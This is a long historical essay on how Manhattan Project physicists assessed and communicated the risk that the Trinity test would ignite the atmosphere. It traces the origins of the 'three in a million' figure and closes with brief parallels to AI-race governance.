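*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) quotes Kenneth Bainbridge, the Harvard physicist who directed Trinity, on another reason for a test besides the uncertainty over the new design. If an untested bomb failed over enemy territory, the enemy might recover the plutonium. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, then ordered the test for 16 July.

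The final go-ahead depended on the weather. The test was planned for 4 a.m., but a storm moved in, and rain would have brought radioactive debris down on the surrounding area. At about 4.45 the meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, forecast that conditions at 5.30 would be "possible but not ideal". Carr writes that senior leaders decided to proceed on that basis. Bainbridge unlocked the master switches, and the timing sequence began at 5.09. In the last 45 seconds, only Donald Hornig, a young chemist at a cut-off switch, could have stopped the test on purpose. He waited for an order to abort, but none came, and the bomb went off at 5.29.

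Trinity did have a safety committee, with Oppenheimer's brother Frank in the chair. Carr describes extensive preparations for fallout:

- In May the laboratory blew up about 100 tons of TNT threaded with radioactive liquid, to see how an explosion would spread the material.
- A detachment of 144 soldiers, with 140 vehicles, stood ready to evacuate people living nearby.
- About three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer put in writing that even on "the most extreme assumptions" no community would receive a lethal or serious dose of radiation.

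Oppenheimer's statement is dated, and he wrote it for this particular test. Nobody has produced an equivalent document for atmospheric ignition. This may be partly because the organisers regarded fallout as a real possibility and ignition as a closed question. They could also respond to fallout by waiting for better weather or moving people away, whereas no evacuation would have helped if the atmosphere had ignited.

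A committee reviewed the laboratory's programme in 1943, and Hawkins and colleagues devote a section to its report. But neither Serber nor Bethe mentions this committee when recalling how the physicists dealt with ignition. The only numerical limit on the risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported in 1959 that Compton had set it at about three in a million. No wartime document containing such a limit has surfaced.

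Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's much better one, so it would be odd for Compton to have applied a limit. Bethe thought this was why Compton still had the idea "spooking in his mind" after the war. Bethe was speaking nearly fifty years later and may not have known everything that Compton read. But if he was right, Compton, the senior official whom Oppenheimer had consulted about the danger, never examined the argument that ruled it out.

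In practice, the question of atmospheric ignition seems to have gone to the best available expert, and everyone else accepted the answer. Los Alamos often worked this way. On 14 July, two days before Trinity, physicists set off a full-size copy of the bomb without its plutonium, and the first results suggested that the real one would fail. Bethe went through the data over the next few hours and concluded that it would most likely work, and preparations continued. This way of deciding was fast and usually sensible, and Bethe was right about both ignition and the implosion. But a mistake about the implosion would have wasted some plutonium and delayed the project by several months, and the laboratory used much the same procedure for ignition, where everyone's life depended on the answer.

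### Who knew?

Groves did not yet direct the project when Teller asked his question. Serber first met Groves when the general came to Berkeley that October. It isn't clear when Groves first heard of the danger, but he knew by the eve of the test, when Fermi's joking bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world annoyed him. James Conant also knew. He was president of Harvard and, with Vannevar Bush, one of the two civilian scientists who oversaw the bomb for the government. Wellerstein quotes Conant's description of the flash, which was so bright and long that Conant thought the atmosphere had ignited. He remembered ignition as something people had "once discussed as a possibility" and had joked about a few minutes before.

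The physicist Emilio Segrè briefly had the same thought, according to the recollections in the Harvard Gazette's *Now I have become death, the destroyer of the worlds* (2025). The idea was therefore fairly well known among the senior people at the site, and two of the government's representatives also knew of it. But Conant's words suggest that he knew of it as an old worry, not that he had examined a calculation or had to approve one.

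It is harder to find evidence that the question reached the politicians above them. The physicists could have raised it through the scientific panel that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had in June 1945. Its members were Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, and at least three of them knew about atmospheric ignition. In his introduction to Serber's book, Richard Rhodes says the panel spent a weekend considering whether a harmless demonstration of the bomb might persuade Japan to surrender, and concluded that it would not, but he does not mention any discussion of ignition. Teller's letter of October 1945, which does discuss ignition, is in the panel's file among the War Department's papers, but he wrote it after the test and it concerned the hydrogen bomb.

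According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), nearly half a million people lived within 150 miles of the bomb, some only 12 miles away, and the government neither warned nor evacuated any of them beforehand. Carr reports that the organisers chose 4 a.m. partly because most people in the area would be asleep. They also prepared two false press releases. One blamed the explosion on an ammunition dump, and the other, for use if people had to be evacuated, added that the dump had contained gas shells. Governments elsewhere had no say, although their people had just as much at stake if the air ignited.

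The public got some reassurance after the war, when Time reported that Bethe had told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the atmosphere or the sea. The story became widely known only with Buck's article in 1959, fourteen years after the test, too late for anyone to object to it.

### Hitler and the "glowing star"

The German government had heard of a similar danger in 1942. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, described this in his memoir, *Inside the Third Reich*. He had asked Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German uranium project, whether scientists could be certain of controlling a nuclear chain reaction or whether it might keep going. Heisenberg gave no final answer. Inside Science quotes Speer as writing that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the Earth under his rule might become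 "a glowing star".

According to a reader's comment on Wellerstein's blog, Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* that he found no evidence that the Manhattan Project's scientists ever told American civilian authorities about the danger. The scientists presumably decided among themselves that the risk was acceptable. Ellsberg contrasts this with Germany, where the scientists discussed the danger with Hitler, who rejected the bomb.

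The last step is doubtful. Nautilus explains that Germany never pursued a bomb with much conviction because its scientists doubted they could deliver one in time to affect the war. The government funded the V-2 rocket instead. Speer was also asking about a different danger from Teller's, runaway fission, which cannot spread through air. By Speer's account, Hitler sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire, so he hardly seems to have been weighing evidence. He had heard about the danger from a minister who had not received a clear answer himself.

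Ellsberg is more convincing about the United States, although according to Serber, somebody in Washington had a document that mentioned ignition and kept asking about it. Bush and Conant were civilians, and at least Conant knew of the idea. But the scientists seem never to have explained the risk to Roosevelt, Truman or a member of the cabinet and asked for a decision. A president would have had to take the physics on trust, but he could have asked who had checked it, whether somebody independent should look at it again, and whether the test was worth even a very small risk.

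### The schedule and the secrecy

The case for taking such a risk had changed by July 1945. In Michigan in 1942, Compton and Oppenheimer had pressed on because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, but Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity. The war against Japan was still a serious reason for haste. American planners expected an invasion to kill tens of thousands of Americans, and Hawkins and colleagues recall that, once explosive material became available, the laboratory counted every month of delay as a loss to the war. There is no sign that Germany's defeat led anyone to reconsider the question of ignition.

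The exact date depended on diplomacy. Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, outside Berlin, to discuss the future of Europe and the war in the Pacific, and his government wanted him to know whether the bomb worked. Carr writes that the test "would not be postponed". When the storm arrived, the organisers delayed the test by an hour and a half, even though more people would be awake to see it, but they kept to the same day.

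The deadline probably did not rush the ignition calculation, since the physicists had accepted the answer long before. The deadline would have mattered more if someone had raised a new doubt in the second week of July. Konopinski and Teller's longer calculation had presumably taken much more than a day. Repeating it properly would have meant sending Truman to Potsdam without the news he wanted, which gave anyone with a vague worry a strong reason to keep quiet.

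Secrecy limited who could check the argument. The Army normally gave each group only the information it needed for its own work. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the scientists insisted on free discussion inside Los Alamos, and that isolating the site on a remote mesa helped stop secrets from spreading through their professional contacts outside. The available reviewers therefore included some of the best physicists in the world, and they could talk to one another openly, but all of them worked on the bomb.

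Serber gives two examples of how secrecy could hinder scientific checking. Gregory Breit, who ran the work on bomb design before Oppenheimer, was so secretive that nobody found out how he had arrived at his estimates, which Serber had heard were wrong by orders of magnitude. Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist at the University of Illinois, worked out the theory of the nuclear reactor for himself. The authorities never let him join a secret project, probably because he had relatives in Germany, and colleagues who knew about the work had to pretend not to understand him or not to care. Goldhaber could very likely have followed the nitrogen argument too, but nobody was free to show it to him.

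An outsider did object once the bomb was public knowledge. In early 1946, the United States was preparing to test atomic bombs in the Pacific, including one under water. Percy Bridgman, who was about to win the Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe to ask whether an explosion might start fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" would look very weak to an outsider. He also feared a public reaction against science if people later learned how thin the evidence had been. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor as director of Los Alamos, forwarded the letter to Groves on 13 March. Wellerstein wonders whether it prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write LA-602, which would fit the timing, though he has no proof.

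## How confident were they, and where does "three in a million" come from?

Writers on Trinity tend to quote one of three figures for how likely the physicists thought atmospheric ignition was. Fermi supposedly said 10 per cent, Compton slightly less than three in a million, and Bethe zero. No known document from before the test contains any of these figures. They come from recollections and retellings, mostly decades later. People who wrote about it nearer the time gave no numbers.

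### What people wrote between 1945 and 1947

The earliest account is Conant's *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*, which he wrote in Washington on the afternoon of 17 July 1945, the day after the explosion. During the countdown he lay on his stomach about ten miles from the bomb, facing away from it. He thought the atmosphere had ignited, but the thought can't have lasted long. He rolled over as quickly as he could and watched the fireball through dark glass, and most of the rest of his notes concerns the blast, the cheering and guesses about the explosion's size. He ended by comparing the light to the end of the world and wondering whether his impression was "only premature on a time scale of years", by which he presumably meant nuclear war.

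Conant had guessed that the bomb would equal 4,400 tons of TNT, and the actual yield was more than four times that. The flash also lasted longer than he had expected. To somebody ten miles away, the start of atmospheric ignition would look like a flash that didn't stop. *James B. Conant on Trinity (1945)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares his reaction to that of Harold Agnew, who watched the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952 and felt the heat build for so long that he began to worry it would never stop. Conant was a chemist, so his notes are weak evidence of what the theorists believed, but they do show that people were still thinking about atmospheric ignition that morning.

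The theorists were unsure how big the explosion would be. The senior scientists each put a dollar into a pool on its size, with guesses from zero to Teller's 45,000 tons. Bethe chose 8,000 and Oppenheimer 300. But this uncertainty hardly affected the question of ignition. The bomb contained 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, which Wellerstein estimates would have released about 105,000 tons if every nucleus had split. By the later arithmetic of LA-602, even that would have been too little to heat enough air, by a factor of more than 20 million. Science Musings (1992), retelling Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, describes the scientists as "utterly convinced" that even the most optimistic estimate of its power left the air too cool to ignite.

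Teller's letter to Fermi of October 1945 is more informative. Restricted Data describes it as a sort of list of frequently asked questions about the hydrogen bomb. Teller wrote that the risk had been higher at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. He was confident because energy would be no more concentrated in a hydrogen bomb than in an atomic one. Three atomic bombs had exploded by October without igniting the air, which is probably a large part of why the physicists no longer had to extrapolate as far. So the letter doesn't imply that anyone had found a mistake in the wartime calculation.

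Wellerstein reasonably suspects exaggeration, but Teller was writing to a man who had been at Trinity, knew the physics, and would have noticed an absurd remark. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints a comment in which Wellerstein says that in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked Gregory Breit's group to redo the ignition calculation from first principles. Wellerstein doubts that Teller expected trouble, but Teller evidently thought the question was worth checking again.

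Bethe's first public statement was milder than his later ones. In his *Bulletin* article of March 1946, he called the public's concern about a chain reaction in air or water "very well taken" and said the matter needed examining in great detail. In 1991 he told Horgan that the idea was "absolute nonsense". He reached the same conclusion both times, but in 1946 he thought a sensible person might need persuading.

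In the official history they wrote in 1946 and 1947, Hawkins and colleagues said the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere was "assured by science and common sense", the most confident statement of the period. The surrounding passage, which Restricted Data quotes, is more careful. They based their confidence mainly on the electrical repulsion between nuclei. They acknowledged a remaining "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth, since matter can in theory turn into energy, but cited the general stability of matter in the universe as an argument against it.

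They also considered whether exploding stars might be a sign that nuclear reactions can run away in nature. They admitted an "almost complete absence of real knowledge" but reported the general belief that gravity powered these explosions. This reassurance turned out to be partly wrong, because astronomers now attribute novae, and one common type of supernova, to runaway fusion. That fusion takes place in the extremely dense matter of white dwarf stars, so it poses no threat to air.

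### Fermi's bets and the 10 per cent

Several witnesses agree that Fermi joked about ignition at Trinity. Groves recalled that Fermi offered wagers on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy the whole world or just New Mexico (Slashdot reproduces this account from an oral history by Garrett Graff). Conant wrote the next day of joking a few minutes before the explosion, which fits this story. Bethe told Horgan that Fermi didn't believe ignition was possible and only wanted "to relieve the tension", and that a few people may have taken the bet.

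We can't infer from the bets what odds Fermi believed in. Ignition would have killed everyone at the test site even if it burned only New Mexico, so nobody there could have collected on a bet for ignition or had to pay out on a bet against it.

Jason Matheny, then the director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave a separate figure when he told Axios that "by one account" Fermi thought the probability was as high as 10 per cent. He cites no source for this in the statement as CSET reproduces it. He also said the calculations showing ignition to be impossible came only after Trinity, perhaps thinking of LA-602, which dates from 1946. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) omits "by one account" and states that Fermi privately put the chance of global ruin at about 10 per cent on the day of the test.

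Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) gives a fuller version, which Future and Cosmos' *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018) quotes. In it, Fermi says that it would be a miracle if the atmosphere ignited, then adds, "I reckon the chance of a miracle to be about ten percent." Ellsberg took the quotation from somebody else, and no 1945 record of the remark has turned up.

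The wording gives a strong clue to what Fermi meant, if he said it. Jones, in *Where Is Everybody?*, collected recollections of a walk to lunch at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950, that became famous because Fermi asked over the meal why no extraterrestrials had visited. On the way there, as Teller remembered it, Fermi asked him how probable it was that within ten years they would have clear evidence of an object moving faster than light. Teller said one in a million. Fermi said that was much too low and that the figure was more like 10 per cent, which Teller called "the well known figure for a Fermi miracle". (Konopinski was there too. He remembered only that the numbers changed rapidly as the two men argued.)

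So 10 per cent was a running joke, at least by 1950, and Fermi's friends would have recognised it. It is almost certainly a mistake to read it as a real estimate of the risk at Trinity. But Fermi's joke about light was also a serious objection to Teller's readiness to put a tiny number on physics that nobody had yet explored. Ellsberg writes that Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible. According to Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted by CounterPunch, Fermi worried that the extreme heat might bring out undiscovered phenomena. This contradicts Bethe's recollection that Fermi didn't believe ignition was possible, though perhaps not by much, since Fermi, as an experimentalist, could have thought it wildly unlikely and still disliked hearing a theorist call it impossible.

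### Pearl Buck's article

The public had heard of the danger well before Pearl Buck wrote about it in 1959. In 1945 Senator Richard Russell of Georgia asked Groves about newspaper reports that some scientists thought a large number of atomic bombs might turn the world into "a new star". JF Ptak Science Books (2019) reprints the question and describes Groves's answer as brusque. Buck added a story from inside the project and the figure of "three in a million".

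Buck's article, "The bomb – the end of the world?", appeared in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck had won the Nobel Prize in Literature and had no scientific background. She described a conversation in which Compton told her about Oppenheimer's visit to Michigan. Near the end, as Inside Science quotes her, she wrote that Compton would not proceed if calculation proved that the chances of vaporising the Earth were "more than approximately three in one million", and added, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less -- and the project continued."

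Buck therefore reported both the threshold above which Compton would have stopped and a calculated result just below it. This is a strange coincidence, because the behaviour of nitrogen has no connection to a figure Compton chose in advance. Perhaps there was only one number, and either Compton or Buck turned it into two.

Compton had told much of the same story three years earlier in his memoir, *Atomic Quest*. He wrote that the bombs must never be made without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea, but he attached no number to this condition. He also wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run "a chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind", and Buck's article quotes him saying almost exactly this. Ball, in Nautilus, notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat the memoir nearly word for word, and wonders how much of the interview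 took place.

Buck paraphrased the three-in-a-million figure rather than quoting Compton directly, so it rests on her understanding of what he said about events 17 years earlier. It also fits poorly with Compton's memoir, in which he seems unwilling to take any chance at all. He may have meant three in a million as a way of saying "practically none". Compton died in 1962, before people began to dispute the figure, and nobody seems to have asked him about it.

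No calculation that yields such a probability has ever been found. The surviving work produces a safety factor instead, and to get from that to a probability, somebody would have had to judge how wrong the inputs might be. Take the wartime result, a safety factor of 60 at a temperature of 3 MeV, and suppose that the possible errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The probability that the true factor is below 1 is then

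P = Φ(−ln 60 / ln k),

where k is the size of a typical error and Φ gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. If the typical error is a factor of 2, P is about two in a billion. With a factor of 2.5 it is about four in a million, and with a factor of 3 it is about one in ten thousand. A physicist who wanted a figure close to Buck's could have produced one this way, but a slightly different guess about the errors would have changed it enormously. There is no sign that anyone at Los Alamos tried. Even this exercise applies only to air at 3 MeV, which no bomb could produce.

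CounterPunch also says that Groves officially forbade the test unless the risk was zero, but it cites no such order.

### Dudley, Bethe and the life of the number

In November 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He warned that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the nitrogen of the air and the hydrogen of the oceans, and he cited Buck's figure, which might otherwise have stayed in an old Sunday supplement. According to Restricted Data, he mainly wanted somebody to rerun the calculation on a modern computer.

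Dudley got a quick response. The government's energy research agency asked the Livermore weapons laboratory for its view, and the laboratory's director, Batzel, replied on 23 December. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reported new computer calculations and concluded that it was "completely impossible" for the air or the sea to sustain fusion. Batzel declined to address Dudley's confusion about several other matters, including "aether energy".

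Bethe answered in the *Bulletin* in 1976. He wrote that there had never been a probability of slightly less than three in a million, because "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war, but objected to adding a false reason to the many good ones for opposing it. Dudley conceded some points and raised new possibilities, including fusion of ordinary hydrogen in the sea. According to Inside Science, the editor then closed the correspondence, saying that another reply from Bethe might start a series of responses that the *Bulletin* probably could not contain.

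By this stage the limit had dropped out of the argument. In the exchange with Bethe, three in a million was simply the probability that physicists had supposedly calculated. Later retellings altered the number too. In the addendum to his Bethe interview, Horgan has Compton approving the test after calculating odds slightly below "one in three million", and Horgan repeats this in 2023. One in three million is nine times smaller than three in one million. The retelling also makes Compton approve the Trinity test, whereas Buck wrote about whether he would proceed with the project, and by July 1945 the test was in other hands. (The number has gone on travelling. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark gave the name "Compton constant" to the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI.)

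### Chance and credence

Bethe called ignition impossible, and Compton apparently gave it a small probability. Both could have been sincere, because "probability" can mean two things. A physical chance is a property of the event itself, like the chance that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour. A credence is a person's degree of belief, which depends on what that person knows. For example, the trillionth decimal digit of pi is fixed, but somebody who has never looked it up should have a credence of about one in ten that it is a 7.

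Atmospheric ignition is much more like the digit of pi than like radioactive decay. The properties of nitrogen are fixed, and if they don't allow the reaction to spread, a million Trinity tests would ignite the atmosphere zero times, not three. In this sense Bethe was right that ignition is not a matter of probabilities.

But Compton had to form a view before he knew whether nitrogen's properties allowed ignition. He had heard Oppenheimer's alarm and, by Bethe's account, never saw the calculations that countered it, so the only reasonable probability for him to assign was one above zero. Three in a million would mean he thought ignition slightly less likely than a fair coin landing heads 18 times in a row.

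Teller's letter also makes sense only as a statement about credence. The air was the same in October 1945 as in July, so the physical chance that a bomb like Trinity's would ignite it had not changed. But the physicists knew more by October. When Teller wrote that the risks had been greater at the first test, he must have meant that the physicists had been less justified in ruling out ignition then.

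Bethe's reply to Dudley doesn't address this. He wrote it three decades after Trinity, when there had been hundreds of atmospheric tests and physicists had measured the nitrogen reaction in the laboratory. It is excellent evidence about nitrogen but little evidence of how sure anyone should have been in July 1945, because somebody who has made an undetected mistake can feel just as certain as somebody who hasn't. The distinction doesn't justify Buck's figure either. A credence should rest on evidence, and it is hard to see what evidence Compton could have had in 1942 for three in a million rather than thirty in a million, or a number a hundred times smaller.

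### Whom to believe

Bethe is probably the best witness to his own state of mind. His story stayed consistent for 45 years, and Serber remembered him dismissing the idea of atmospheric ignition within hours. Bethe told Horgan that his worry at Trinity was the initiator, the small device that supplied the first neutrons. He had helped design it, and feared that it would fail and the bomb would fizzle. One would expect this kind of worry if he had stopped thinking about the atmosphere.

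Bethe is less reliable on what other people thought. Wellerstein comments in Horgan that Bethe was "pretty sick of this issue" by 1991 and was probably playing down the concern that remained in 1945. Bethe's statements about Compton are also in tension. In 1976 he blamed Buck for misunderstanding Compton, but in 1991 he said that Compton himself had never put the idea to rest. If the 1991 version is right, Buck may have conveyed Compton's unease faithfully, even if she misreported the number.

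The best challenge to Bethe's account comes from Ellsberg, who argues that most histories are wrong to describe ignition as a settled impossibility well before the test. He had talked to David Hawkins, the lead writer of the official history. According to Future and Cosmos, Hawkins told him "firmly" that before Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki the theorists never confirmed by calculation that the chance was zero. Ellsberg adds that the experimentalists would in any case have known that a calculation can contain an error or leave something out. (The blog is useful only for its quotations from Ellsberg. Its own explanation has neutrons carrying the bomb's chain reaction through the oxygen and nitrogen of the air, which cannot happen.)

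Hawkins's account is worth taking seriously. He worked as an aide at Los Alamos from 1943, and the Nuclear Museum's *David Hawkins's Interview* notes that as the project's historian he had free access to all the leading people, including Oppenheimer and Teller. But he was a philosopher by training and relied on the physicists for the physics. What he told Ellsberg is also closer to his official history than it first appears. In that history, he called ignition by the known reactions impossible but left open a "philosophic possibility" of something unknown. Someone who believes both would not agree that the calculations had proved the chance to be zero.

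Wellerstein has changed his view slightly. In 2012 he wrote that people at the time knew ignition to be physically impossible. In 2023, without accepting all of Ellsberg's case, he credited Ellsberg with showing that the idea "wasn't quite as dismissible as nonsense at the time". His later view seems about right. The documents from 1945 to 1947 deserve more weight than anything people said after Buck's article had made the subject an irritation, and they show physicists who were very confident but not quite as certain as Bethe later sounded. The theorists who had done the work probably thought ignition far less likely than three in a million. Conant and Compton, who had only heard the answer from others, were less sure.

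## What standard of proof did they apply?

Nobody on the Manhattan Project seems to have written down how sure the physicists had to be that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere before they set one off. But they stopped worrying about ignition and carried on, so something must have satisfied them. Several things could have done so, though some fit the record much better than others: a calculation that came out safe even with the worst plausible numbers, a fixed limit on the probability of disaster, agreement among the people who understood the physics, or just the fact that nobody could describe a way for the air to burn.

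### Assuming the worst

Near the start of LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that because so much was uncertain, they would proceed by "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". This amounts to a standard of proof in which they give each doubtful quantity the most dangerous value it could reasonably have, and call the bomb safe if the air still loses energy faster than it gains it. A safety factor of 1.6 meets that standard. Engineers often want a larger factor, but they usually apply it to a realistic load, such as the traffic expected on a bridge. The 1.6 is the margin left after assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch with enough energy to clear the barrier.

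LA-602 came too late to show what standard of proof the physicists required at Trinity. However, the wartime calculation also used the largest cross section that theory allowed, so they were probably following much the same policy by 1943. The official history, quoted in Nautilus, summarizes the result by saying that energy loss would exceed energy production "by a reasonable factor" at any temperature. This does not specify how large the factor had to be. Because the factor was 60 at 3 MeV, nobody had to decide whether a factor of 6 would have been enough.

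Assuming the worst can't have been the whole standard, because it works only for quantities someone has identified. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could exaggerate the cross section, but they couldn't assign a worst value to the unspecified "less simple mode of burning". Applied strictly, their policy would have required them to assume that such a mode existed, and no safety argument could have passed.

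### A limit on the probability

Compton's threshold of about three in a million, which Pearl Buck reported in 1959, is the only limit anyone has attributed to the project. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a survey of five such cases, concludes that Compton probably did set the limit, because he never disputed Buck's article. He had three years to do so and was still lecturing in the month before he died. His silence is some evidence, but people leave mistakes in Sunday supplements uncorrected for many reasons.

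Even if Compton had a limit of three in a million in mind, nobody could have applied it directly, because a safety factor of 60 is not a probability and can't be compared with one.

The limit also fits badly with how people behaved. Buck put the calculated risk only slightly below it, and physicists who believed that should have rechecked the calculation whenever they found that fusion happened more readily than expected. In 1943, the cross section for deuterium-tritium fusion turned out to be far larger than Bethe had thought credible, but as far as the surviving records show, nobody redid the nitrogen calculation because of it.

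In his memoir, Compton demanded a "firm and reliable conclusion." That standard concerns the quality of the argument rather than the size of a probability, and it is closer to the standard the project applied.

### Agreement among the experts

Oppenheimer stopped worrying when he heard Bethe's answer. Teller's agreement probably counted for even more, because he had raised the alarm, and convincing the person who first objected is a harder test of an argument than convincing only its inventor.

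But Teller was a critic with a stake in the result. If the air could ignite, the hydrogen bomb he hoped to build would presumably have been the first project cancelled. The experts also relied on the same theory, so if Gamow's formula had been badly wrong for nitrogen, ten physicists using it would all have agreed on the wrong answer.

The agreement may not have been complete either. In Ellsberg's account, Fermi did not accept that ignition was impossible, and Bethe recalled that Compton was still uneasy after the war. Neither man's doubts delayed the project, which seems to have needed agreement from the few people who had worked on the problem, mainly Bethe, Teller and Konopinski, but not from every senior scientist.

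### No known way for the air to burn

In the official history, Hawkins and colleagues called fusion "the only method now known" by which such a catastrophe could happen, and they considered it out of the question. Bethe reasoned similarly in his 1946 article, writing that existing theory could settle the matter without going beyond "the range of well explored phenomena". He allowed that some scientists might see "a remote chance" that theoretical physics was wrong at some point that mattered, but he replied that nuclear war was an immeasurably greater danger. He was surely right, but the danger of war doesn't reduce the chance that the theory was wrong.

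The same article gives a better answer based on the stars, where the elements abundant in air and water are also abundant. If their nuclei reacted readily at any temperature up to 20 million degrees, the stars would have used them up or be producing much more energy. This is evidence even against reactions nobody has thought of, because it doesn't matter which reaction would have consumed the nitrogen. Bethe treated it only as supplementary evidence, since estimates of the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

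In practice, the burden of proof shifted to the people who were worried. In the summer of 1942, Teller described a specific way the air could burn, and his colleagues had to answer him. After they did, anyone still worried had to propose a new mechanism. Bridgman had none when he wrote to Bethe in 1946, and the underwater test that worried him went ahead that July.

The nearest thing to a standard was probably that every way of igniting the air anyone could describe had to fail by a wide margin, even with pessimistic numbers. The theorists who had worked on the problem judged whether it did. This is a demanding test for dangers someone has thought of, but how well it guards against others depends on how well physicists understand the conditions involved. They had a fairly good understanding of conditions at the temperatures a fission bomb produces in air.

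### What the physicists went without

Several things that one might expect in a safety argument of this importance were missing in July 1945:

- The physicists had no measured cross section for nitrogen. This mattered less than it seems, because they had already assumed a very high value.
- No reviewer without a stake in the project is known to have checked the calculation.
- Nobody had fixed a threshold in writing beforehand, so nobody could tell whether the physicists were becoming easier to satisfy. When the later calculation found a margin of only 1.6, at a higher temperature than the wartime figure of 60, they still concluded that the air was safe.
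- Nobody outside the project had consented to the risk.

William Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI working on how to control advanced AI, draws on the Manhattan Project to consider what decisions like this require. In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), he argues that people who have put great effort into building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong. He wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision.

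Saunders also criticises the project for keeping most of Congress in the dark. He accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary, but thinks that a fear of leaks should rest on a specific threat. One way round the problem, he suggests, is to ask people about hypothetical situations in advance. For atmospheric ignition this might have worked. Whether very hot nitrogen can sustain fusion is a respectable question in astrophysics, and somebody could have put it to an outside theorist without mentioning a bomb. (A theorist as good as Goldhaber might have guessed why they were asking.)

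In a discussion of *Principles for the AGI Race* on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk, some readers had reservations about wide consultation. They objected that broad groups are often more confused than narrow ones, and that organisations under public pressure turn to public relations instead of telling the truth. Serber, who resented the repeated questions from Washington, might well have sympathised. But asking two outside physicists to check a calculation is much narrower consultation than a referendum. Another proposal in the discussion was to look at how many people without a conflict of interest had thought carefully about a decision, how varied they were, and how far they agreed. It seems that nobody without a conflict of interest had thought carefully about the Trinity decision.

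### Was it beyond reasonable doubt?

Saunders wrote in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that calculations before Trinity had shown "beyond reasonable doubt" that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. A reader replied that the calculations were good but "definitively not beyond reasonable doubt". Fermi and others kept rechecking them until the day of the test, which they would not have done if they had been satisfied. The reader added that people who quote LA-602 to show that the question was settled tend to leave out its last sentence, which calls for further work.

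Bethe's article of 1946 gives the best support for Saunders. In it, Bethe considered what would happen if a bomb heated the surrounding water to 20 million degrees, the temperature he took for the centre of the Sun. Even the most probable reactions he discussed would supply energy at least 10²⁶ times too slowly to replace what radiation carried away. Even if he had underestimated the reactions by a factor of a million and overestimated the radiation by the same factor, the energy supply would still fall short by a factor of 10¹⁴. A real bomb would heat the water to only about 1 million degrees, where the shortfall is much greater. Bethe published this eight months after Trinity, but the theory dated from before the war, so the physicists could have made the same argument in July 1945.

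The rechecking is weaker evidence than the reader suggests. The comment cites no source for it, and there is little other sign of it after 1943. People also recheck things they are almost certain about when a mistake would be terrible. If a physicist put the chance of ignition at one in a billion, the expected loss among the 2.3 billion people then alive would still be about two lives, which would justify another week's work if that work had a good chance of exposing any mistake. Rechecking therefore shows that the physicists took the stakes seriously, but it is weak evidence of how much doubt they had.

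LA-602's last sentence is harder to dismiss, because Konopinski and Teller knew the calculation better than almost anyone and still found its experimental basis unsatisfactory. Even the often-quoted reassurance that it is "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread is weaker than it sounds. It is also unreasonable to expect the next card from a shuffled pack to be the ace of spades, but the chance is 1 in 52, which is far too high when everyone is at risk. However, Trinity was a much easier case than the full range Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were writing about, which covered every bomb then under consideration, including hydrogen bombs, and air at more than 100 billion degrees.

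So Saunders seems to be right about Trinity, at least for the reactions that physicists knew of, and his critic is right that the written argument for bombs in general was unfinished. But "beyond reasonable doubt" is a poor standard for this decision. It comes from criminal trials, where a wrong conviction is terrible for one defendant. Courts generally avoid putting a number on it, but if it meant 99 per cent certainty, it would allow a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, or 23 million expected deaths. Saunders would require more certainty than that, since he thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably have been too high.

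### What three in a million means in lives

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. If the chance of ignition was three in a million, the expected number of deaths was

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900.

The figure of 6,900 deaths from ignition is an average of two possible outcomes, weighted by probability, in which everyone dies or, far more probably, nobody does. It is still useful for comparing the risk with other ways of losing or saving lives. AI Impacts, which rounds the figure to 7,000, notes that three in a million is of the same order as the chance of dying in a single skydiving jump. Unlike most people put at risk by the test, however, skydivers choose to take that risk.

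Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. AI Impacts cites an analysis that estimates there could be between 10¹³ and 10⁵⁴ future people. The table uses the lowest figure, ten trillion.

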